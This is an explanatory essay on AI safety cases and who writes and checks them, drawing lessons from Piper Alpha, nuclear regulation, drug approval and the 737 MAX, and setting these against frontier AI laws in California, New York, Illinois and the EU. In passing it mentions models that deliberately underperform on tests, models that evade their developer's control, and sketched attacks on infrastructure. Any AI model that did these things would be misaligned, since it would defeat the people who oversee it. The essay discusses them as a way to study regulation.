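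In all three counter-cases, the team argues that Google DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. If the developer bears the burden of proof, showing that the conclusion is unjustified is enough to defeat a safety case. A full opposing case would also set out how the system could cause harm and how likely that was. The team sketched ways the model could cause a disaster, including attacks on national infrastructure and disruption of Google's services, but didn't know enough to develop them very far.

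Much of the missing information was basic. The published safety case covered "internal deployment", and the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant one group of researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They had no description of the tools attached to the model and no hazard analysis. They weren't sure whether the company had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it as research. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had no other contact with the company. They spent part of their four person-months reconstructing material that the developer may already have had. With closer contact, they say, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for what was missing.

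The team suggests that reviewers assess the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that it doesn't influence them. They think companies should still write their own safety cases, and that counter-cases would be a good way to argue with them. They also worry that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases at all. Google DeepMind had exposed itself to criticism by publishing an unusually explicit one, whereas the team would have had nothing to criticize if a company had published nothing.

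The exercise also lacked a decision-maker who had to choose between the two sides. The review appeared ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

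## What happens when the regulator does the analysis

Nobody could rule on the objections that outsiders raised to Google DeepMind's safety case. A regulator can rule on objections and also do some of the analysis itself. It might write safety rules and inspect companies against them, repeat parts of the analysis that a company submits, or write the whole safety case. Britain's Department of Energy took the first approach in the North Sea until Piper Alpha, and ONR takes the second with nuclear plants. Wilkinson mentions "a wish in some quarters" for the third, with regulators duplicating the operator's work, but he names nobody who wants this and raises the idea only to reject it.

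### Inspecting against the rules

Offshore operators in the 1980s worked under a 1971 Act and several sets of regulations. Barrell lists regulations on operational safety, health and welfare, on emergency procedures, and on construction and survey. The Department of Energy sent inspectors to the platforms, but a minister explained in Hansard (1988) that no inspector was responsible for a particular platform. Inspectors from different disciplines visited each platform to give it as wide a spread of expertise as possible.

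Wilkinson and Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, recommend almost the reverse. In *A Model for Best Practice Safety Regulation in the Mining Industry* (Hopkins and Wilkinson, 2005), they want one inspector to have overall responsibility for a site and to call in specialists when necessary. If mechanical and electrical engineers each look only at issues in their own field, they say, the regulator can miss how well the company controls its hazards as a whole. Several of Piper Alpha's systems failed together, and a specialist checking any one of them beforehand might have found little wrong with it.

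The inspectors examined a sample of each platform's arrangements and judged the rest from that sample. They visited Piper Alpha in June 1988, weeks before the fire. Wakeham told Parliament that inspectors had found a number of deficiencies there, but according to Vielvoye, Cullen found a "striking contrast" between the inspectors' findings and the evidence at his inquiry.

Enforcement depended heavily on accidents. Frank Dobson said in a debate recorded in Hansard that no prosecutions between 1987 and 1989 had come from routine inspections, while seven accidents had led to prosecutions. The department had investigated only 40 per cent of fatal and serious accidents. It also kept no record of the hours its inspectors spent on each inspection, so it would have struggled to tell a thorough visit from a quick one.

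The department was short of staff, though opposition MPs gave different figures. Dobson said nine of the 46 jobs in the safety section were vacant, while Gavin Strang said in Hansard's *North Sea Safety* that half the inspectors' posts had been empty. Wakeham blamed strong competition for people with the right skills and said the department had raised their pay by 23 per cent.

More inspectors would still have been checking platforms against the same rules. Cullen thought many of these were too restrictive, because they imposed solutions, and out of date with the technology. He also saw a danger that companies would put compliance ahead of wider safety. But he thought some areas still needed detailed rules.

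### Sampling a nuclear safety case

ONR's assessors also rely on samples, but they sample the licensee's argument as well as its equipment. Dallas (2022), in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, tells them to work out what a good submission should cover before they read much of it. The most serious faults are often omissions, and an inspector who follows the author's text is unlikely to notice them. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case reached much the same view.

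The inspector then reads the main claims broadly and concentrates on whatever is most important, new or uncertain. Dallas recommends a "deep thin slice", in which the inspector traces a narrow topic, sometimes through several levels of references, to the technical basis of the claim. An inspector who is short of time should take fewer samples but examine each one just as deeply. Three or four samples are usually enough to check claims against the actual plant. The inspector should normally choose them, because a licensee might offer its best.

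Such a small sample will usually reveal widespread carelessness but can easily miss an isolated mistake. If careless work has affected half the topics in a safety case, four topics chosen at random will include at least one bad one 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). If it has affected one topic in twenty, the figure is 19 per cent. In the Nimrod safety case, BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards open. Somebody who picked four hazards at random would probably have missed the fatal one, but would have had an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one open hazard. Dallas tells inspectors who find one weakness to suspect others, since it is very unlikely to be the only one.

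Sometimes a licensee has no document to support a claim and asks the inspector to take its word. Dallas allows this in limited circumstances, for example if the safety case would stand without the claim or if the claim is purely factual. The inspector records who gave the assurance, partly to remind that person of their responsibility. METR's assurance checklist serves a similar purpose at AI companies, but METR can't refuse permission if the answers are unsatisfactory.

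ONR also commissions independent work on the most important parts of a safety case. Its assessors relied partly on technical contractors' reviews and analysis for one civil engineering assessment. For the UK HPR1000, a reactor that Chinese and French companies proposed to build in Essex, ONR's *UK HPR1000 Generic Design Assessment* sets out a contract for an independent review of the computer codes used in the safety analysis. An error in one of those codes could affect many calculations, even if each looked sound. Contractors may advise ONR's inspectors but may not make regulatory decisions.

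*Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process* (Jones, Moscrop and colleagues, 2017), written by ONR staff, describes what ONR found through this kind of challenge. Since 2007, ONR has assessed new reactor designs while they are still on paper. The designers tended to build their lists of possible faults from the most extreme failure of each plant system, and often left out other faults. These included failures of supporting systems such as electrical power and cooling, faults while the reactor was shut down, and software errors that could disable several duplicate safety channels at once. ONR also expected designers to show that each safety function could be performed in a second, different way. This sometimes led to physical changes, such as adding a hard-wired protection system in case the computerised one failed.

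Jones and colleagues are describing the value of their own employer's work. But the hard-wired system is a more concrete result than a survey of satisfied managers, and it came from companies that knew a great deal about reactors. Unlike a single designer, ONR sees many companies' work and can notice when one has forgotten something that the others included.

The company still has to solve the problems ONR finds. If the company asks what would satisfy the inspector, Dallas wants the inspector to explain the legal duties and encourage a good solution, but leave the company responsible for it. ONR rates the safety case as the company formally submitted it, ignoring any improvements that resulted from ONR's intervention. If the case needed major changes before ONR could grant permission, ONR later asks why the company's internal checks had passed it.

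### Rerunning the numbers from a drug trial

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States gives the FDA data on individual patients as well as its own conclusions. The FDA's statisticians can then rerun the main calculation, try other reasonable methods, and see whether the result depends on a choice that favors the drug, such as how the company counted patients who dropped out. The law also requires full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective, which makes it harder to report only the best five tests out of ten.

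The FDA's own analysis is useful because much of the evidence is in a dataset that two teams can analyse separately. But the FDA usually hasn't run the trial, and if the company measured the wrong outcome or recruited unsuitable patients, better statistics can't fix the data. An offshore platform has no equivalent dataset. An AI model is somewhere in between, since a regulator with access could rerun the developer's tests on the same model, or devise new ones, far more cheaply than it could repeat a drug trial.

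Doing the analysis can also bring a regulator too close to the applicant. In 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because an interim analysis suggested they would fail, then decided from fuller data that one had succeeded. The FDA had the data and expertise to judge that claim, but some of its staff worked closely with Biogen on interpreting the results and so helped develop the argument the agency was supposed to judge. The two also prepared a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. An FDA statistician disagreed with the favourable reading, and the advisers voted heavily against it. The agency still approved the drug in June 2021, on the grounds that it reduced a protein deposit in the brain. A congressional investigation later criticised the collaboration.

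### How the FAA lost track of a change

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, made the opposite mistake with the Boeing 737 MAX by leaving much of the compliance checking to Boeing's staff. American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to do this work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

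During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could act at low speeds and move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, much further. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training said they did not. An international panel of aviation regulators had already concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

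So the FAA had the information, but the people who needed it didn't. Occidental had the same problem with the missing safety valve. It was reasonable to use the knowledge of Boeing's engineers, who understood the aircraft better than the FAA did. But Boeing was supplying the evidence, writing the argument and doing much of the checking. The FAA at least needed to know when something important had changed, so that it could take back that part of the work.

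AI developers also change their systems between assessment and release, and often after release. A regulator that tested a model in March could be wrong about the version on sale in June, even if no one lied to it.

### Paying people who can argue with the company

*Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) says that many governments make a serious error in thinking they only need to pass a law to have a working safety case regime. Unless the regulator is competent, independent and well resourced, Hopkins expects it to rubber-stamp safety cases. His example is the Nimrod safety case, which never went to an external regulator.

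Hopkins wants inspectors to check on site that each safeguard in the document works, and to be able to talk to company risk managers as equals. Governments would have to pay such inspectors "much higher salaries than are traditionally paid to regulator staff". Hopkins and Wilkinson recommend a separate authority outside normal civil service pay scales, partly because paying some staff in a department a premium would anger the others. They also think a separate body would be less open to political interference and to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

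Hiring consultants instead would avoid the pay scales, but Hopkins and Wilkinson advise against having them assess safety cases. A regulator that contracts the work out doesn't build up expertise, and then struggles to audit the company against the safety case. There are also so few experts that it may be hard to find one who didn't help write it. ONR uses contractors, but its own inspectors still make the judgement, which addresses the loss of expertise better than the shortage of independent experts.

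Britain's railways had a weak regulator under the safety case system that began in 1996, which sought to minimise the inspectorate's part in approving cases. A series of catastrophic accidents followed. Hopkins and Wilkinson say that the system failed to prevent the accidents, but they do not say that it caused them.

James Watson, who ran the American offshore safety regulator, worried that companies would become passive if the government did too much of the work. In remarks that Hopkins quotes, Watson said his agency would do very few audits of companies' new safety management systems itself, because if the industry relied on the government, "they're not going to be engaged in this thing". The Robens committee had the same worry forty years earlier. But a company still manages its own hazards when the regulator audits it, so Watson's argument seems much stronger against a regulator that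 writes the safety case than against one that checks it.

The pay gap is probably wider in frontier AI than it was in the North Sea, because a handful of developers compete for the same few researchers. A regulator would need some of these researchers to review a safety case properly, and many more to write one.

### If the regulator wrote the whole safety case

If a regulator wrote the whole safety case, its author would not profit from approval. Dallas points out that safety competes with cost and deadlines for a company's limited resources, and that the company's staff can fall into groupthink. Inspectors feel some of the same pressure, particularly over time, but less of it. A regulator also answers to the public through ministers, while a company answers mainly to its owners.

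But a government can have its own stake in the industry it regulates. Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for both developing oil and gas and overseeing offshore safety. According to *Piper Alpha* (Scott and Bunn, 2018), Cullen's report called the department unsuitable to run the new regime because of this conflict of interest. Wakeham, who headed the department, told Parliament that Cullen had not based his recommendation on the question of independence (Hansard). The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Still, a government that wants a successful AI industry would face a similar conflict, and moving the work to a separate authority would reduce that conflict but not remove it.

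Public accountability also worked slowly. The Department of Energy didn't send its inspection reports to outside agencies, and MPs learned how weak the inspections had been only after 167 people had died. A regulator that wrote safety cases could publish them, which would be better than a company keeping its document confidential. But publication would face the same commercial and security objections that Anthropic raised over METR's report.

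Doing the analysis would cost the regulator a considerable amount. The companies in Aberdeen University's study committed about £34 million a year to preparing safety cases, nearly as much as the entire budget promised to HSE's offshore division for 1994/95. A government could charge the companies for the work, but it would still have to find people to do it.

The regulator would also lack the operator's knowledge of the plant and would have to get most of its facts from the operator. It could demand documents and interview staff, but it would need to know what to ask for, and the operator would have less reason to search its own records for bad news.

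The most serious difficulty would come after an accident, when the regulator would have to investigate its own analysis. The Department of Energy was in an awkward position after Piper Alpha, even though it had only written rules and inspected the platform. According to Hansard (1988), its director of safety, James Petrie, led the first technical investigation and stepped back once the public inquiry was to take over. Dallas tells ONR's inspectors to keep good records because an accident may happen long after their assessment, and an inquiry could ask whether a reasonable, qualified person would have done the same. An inspector who had written the safety case would have to defend every assumption in it, and might be slow to admit, even before an accident, that one was wrong.

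Prosecuting the operator would also become harder. Hopkins explains that under the British and Australian systems, a cursory attempt to identify hazards doesn't protect a company from liability if a reasonable company would have found more. If the regulator had identified the hazards, the company could say that it had followed the government's own analysis. ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) says that a licensee's prime responsibility for safety "cannot be delegated". A law could keep that rule even if the regulator wrote the safety case, but a jury might find it unfair.

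If the regulator wrote the safety case, no independent body would be left to reject a bad one. The same organisation would choose the evidence, write the argument and decide whether the argument was good enough, so the government would need a second regulator to check the first.

A regulator can control some of a safety case's content without writing all of it. ONR sets numerical targets for radiation doses and lets licensees leave out of the main analysis any fault expected less than once in 100,000 years. The licensee then has to identify the faults and show that its plant can cope with them. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, and knowing the plant well doesn't make the licensee better qualified to answer it.

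### What the AI Security Institute writes

The UK's AI Security Institute produces argument outlines and model tests that could go into a safety case. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues divide the outlines into sketches and templates. A sketch is the institute's best guess at how to argue that a particular system is safe, and a template is a rough argument that somebody can fill in for a particular system. The institute has published part of a template for an inability argument.

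Writing a sketch shows where the argument is weakest before a decision depends on it. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that the same technical questions keep coming up, such as whether testers have found everything a model can do and whether future models might deliberately underperform. They also don't know how to specify the main claim or quantify their confidence in an argument. A regulator that took over the drafting would have the same gaps in knowledge as the developers.

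The institute's tests give it some evidence that doesn't come from the developer. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart published results from their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The topics included biology, cyberattacks and software development. These tests are closer to an ONR contractor's independent calculation than to a safety case, since the two institutes reported what the models could do and left the release decision to the developers.

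Clymer, Buhl, Hilton and their colleagues all leave the safety case for a frontier model to the developer, and none asks a government to write the whole case.

A template could still give the institute considerable influence over what developers write. BP spent months trying to guess what HSE would accept. An AI developer with a government template wouldn't have to guess, and would probably fill in the template. It would then be harder for the developer to leave out an awkward hazard that the institute had thought of, but easier to leave out one that the institute had missed.

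## Whom frontier AI laws require to write and to check

The frontier AI laws passed since 2025 leave it to developers to write the safety cases for their models, and no government writes them itself. The laws differ mainly in who must check what the developer writes.

By December 2026 three American states had frontier AI laws. California's has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's begin in 2028. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute, in a single incident,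 to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Only some kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. California also has a newer law, SB 813, on approving outside assessors.

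| | Who writes | Who checks | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker may see | Who can stop a release because the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer | State offices; no outside audit | Does not arise | Published documents, summaries and incident reports | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | A new state office; no outside audit | Developers pay fees towards the office | Much the same, plus whatever the office requires by rule | Nobody |
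| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | A yearly independent auditor, for compliance | Developer chooses and pays, but not by result | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Nobody |
| California, SB 813 | Not covered | A state-designated organisation, if a developer hires one | Developer chooses and pays, but not by result | Whatever the contract allows | Nobody |
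| EU Code of Practice | Developer | The EU's AI Office and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Developer appoints the evaluators | The Office gets the report; evaluators get "adequate" access | The European Commission, under the AI Act |

New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers details such as the company's addresses and owners, so filing it is not evidence that a model is safe.

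### "Trust but verify"

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it sets danger thresholds, tests for them and reduces the risks, and must follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law's text (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) doesn't require an argument that the model is safe enough or set a maximum acceptable level of risk. A developer could report a serious risk, release the model anyway and still comply, provided its own framework allowed this.

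*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), from a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Regulating AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law aims to produce evidence for later policy. It relies on developers, who hold much of the expertise, to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify what they report.

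This is a modern form of the operator ownership that Robens and Cullen favoured. The company that creates the risk describes how it will control that risk, and the state can penalise the company if it doesn't do what it described. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Cullen had similarly found that offshore rules lagged behind the technology.

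California's SB 53 is much weaker on checking, however. Like the CIMAH regulations for hazardous plants on land, it doesn't make a company wait for anyone to accept its report, but under CIMAH, HSE could keep asking for a better one. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, usually every three months, a summary of the risks from models that a developer uses internally. SB 53 doesn't explicitly empower the office to inspect the developer, demand test results or run its own tests.

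California will therefore rely heavily on employees to tell it when a summary is wrong. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and give whoever used it monthly updates on the investigation. This is an advantage over a system that depends only on documents, since somebody at Occidental knew about each of several faults on Piper Alpha. But these protections don't cover an engineer who notices a problem outside their own job.

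The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Breaking the framework is also a violation, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep it vague. The Carnegie group says California still has to decide how detailed these frameworks should be.

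California also needs people who can read what the companies send. After working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers joined the Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers joined OpenAI.

### What New York took out

The frontier AI law that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit of compliance and banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, Hochul signed on condition that lawmakers amend the law, and the March 2026 amendments removed both provisions.

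The ban was the more important loss for anyone who wants a safety case. Under the ban, a developer would have needed an argument that its model's risk was reasonable. No regulator would have approved the model in advance, but a court could have examined the argument later. Without the ban, a New York developer has to describe its risk management and report its assessments, as in California.

New York's law still has some advantages over California's. Under the text on the New York State Senate's website, the framework must describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, whereas California's law requires only a description. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can make its own rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for more without another statute. But the amendments removed the law's dedicated protections for whistleblowers.

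Another New York State Senate bill would bring back a yearly outside check. The verifier would report whether the developer had followed its framework, which parts of the framework were too unclear to judge compliance, and whether the developer's redactions were lawful. Developers would gain less from making vague promises, because the verifier would have to point them out.

### The Illinois audit

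Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It is the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying only on what developers write about themselves. The audits don't begin until January 2028, so these state laws don't yet require any American developer to undergo one.

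The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. The corrupt auditors in Gujarat were also chosen and paid by the plants they audited. It also isn't obvious what counts as a financial interest, or whether free tokens like METR's would.

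The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions could make it hard to document a complicated technical finding. The Act refers to materials and doesn't expressly give the auditor access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests might have to argue that the tests were necessary.

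The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The auditor must also name the people who did the audit and describe their method and conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

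The state may not see the full report either. The developer sends a redacted copy to the Illinois emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and if they ask for access, the Act again provides for it "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators presumably expected the state to hold one sometimes. The Attorney General might obtain the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the evidence for those grounds might be in the redacted passages. However, developers must describe and justify their redactions as far as secrecy allows.

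### Following a policy and being safe

Illinois requires an independent audit only of whether a developer complied with the law and its own framework. An assessment of whether the model is likely to cause serious harm is also called an "independent audit", but Illinois does not require one.

Suppose a developer's framework requires ten runs of the poor test described earlier, which a safe system passes nine times in ten and an unsafe one eight times in ten. The model passes all ten. An auditor can confirm that the developer ran exactly ten tests, recorded them correctly and hid nothing. Even after this clean audit, a reader who started at even odds should still put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 24 per cent. The audit removes doubt about whether the passes were genuine, but not about how well they distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

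In Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, for example, a compliance auditor could have caught the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a negative one, because the report didn't match the records. The auditor would probably have accepted the coarse answer scale, unless Anthropic's policy had specified a better one. METR found the problem with the scale because it was asking whether the survey supported the conclusion.

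A compliance audit can still prevent much harm. Someone who only checked whether BAE had finished the work on the Nimrod would have found the open hazards. A competent auditor can follow the traces that fraud and neglect leave in records, even without knowing much about the system.

The two kinds of work also overlap. If a framework requires stronger safeguards once AI research has doubled in speed, an auditor has to decide whether the speed has doubled to tell whether the developer has complied. Anthropic and METR couldn't settle that question even with far more access than Illinois guarantees. The Illinois audit also covers the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that wrongly describes a model as low-risk could break that ban, so a determined auditor might reasonably ask what the description was based on. The exception for honest and reasonable mistakes would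 limit this scrutiny.

The Act isn't entirely consistent. It lets federal law replace the state's requirements if federal law requires outside audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and incident reporting. Such an audit sounds closer to a safety judgement than the compliance audit Illinois requires, although both must be "substantially equivalent".

### The European Model Report

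Developers who sign the EU Code have to write something much closer to a safety case. In the Safety and Security Model Report, they must justify why the model's large-scale risks are acceptable, explain the safety margins, and state foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. SB 53 requires neither the justification nor the conditions. Having both lets a reader challenge a specific argument and tell when a change to the model has made that argument out of date.

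The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model reaches the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. Unlike HSE offshore, the Office therefore doesn't accept the report before release, and it may still be reading it while the public is using the model. But the Commission has enforcement powers that the American states lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

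The Code also expects qualified outside evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test the model for each large-scale risk. A developer can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

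These evaluators examine the model's dangers, which an Illinois auditor need not do. But the developer appoints them and writes the conclusion of the report for which they supply evidence. The Code entitles them to adequate access, information and time, but people can easily disagree about what is adequate. The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is sensible when so few organisations can do the work, though a developer that would prefer not to find one could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept.

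A developer can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show by other means that it meets the AI Act.

### Auditors and the standards they lack

People who want stronger audits worry about who will carry them out. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check company finances and stake their reputations on the result. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as an example of the penalty for failure. The example also counts against relying on reputation, because the prospect of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving the accounts.

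California has tried to regulate auditors before requiring audits. It enacted two laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. The first (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to work out by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organisations". Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks, and the agency must have a procedure for removing organisations with conflicts of interest or poor standards. The organisations may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates". Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (2026).

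A developer might still want an audit, because the law makes one relevant, though not conclusive, if somebody sues over harm from its AI system. Developers may therefore look for an auditor whose findings are likely to help them in court.

The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and then bars unregistered people from selling the audits it covers. According to CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Earlier versions also banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version lets auditors seek a job with the company once the report is finished. It has a general rule against relationships that would impair independence, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever enforces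 it.

Illinois, which doesn't license auditors itself, will begin compulsory audits a year before California must have its register ready. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, according to the Transparency Coalition. For now, the supply of auditors looks like a tighter limit than licensing. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify in Illinois at first, since financial auditors may lack the AI expertise and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

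Business groups, by contrast, object that the law is moving before the auditing profession is ready. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a hearing that the register was "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's work. She warned that a register without them would produce audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". Her objection is fair for a register that only lists names, but SB 813 also tells the state to identify standards with the help of working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It would be odd to wait for the profession to mature before giving anyone a reason to join it. The bigger risk may be that the companies being audited help write standards they already meet.

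A more serious version of the objection concerns the science. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and add different expertise. But it says that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure, that nobody can easily predict how people will use a system, and that there is little agreement about the main risks.

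This is a strong reason not to treat a certificate of safety as conclusive. It is a much weaker reason to oppose compliance audits, because an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised without knowing whether they were the best tests. Poor science also weakens the developer's own assessment, so it can't by itself justify leaving that assessment unchecked. But when a developer passes an independent audit, the public may wrongly assume that the auditor found its model safe.

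### Federal proposals

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further and require the largest companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, the first time it has backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. An audit of the models themselves would be more demanding than the Illinois audit of compliance, but "audit" can mean either, so the bill's effect will depend heavily on how Congress defines the auditor's task.

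Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.
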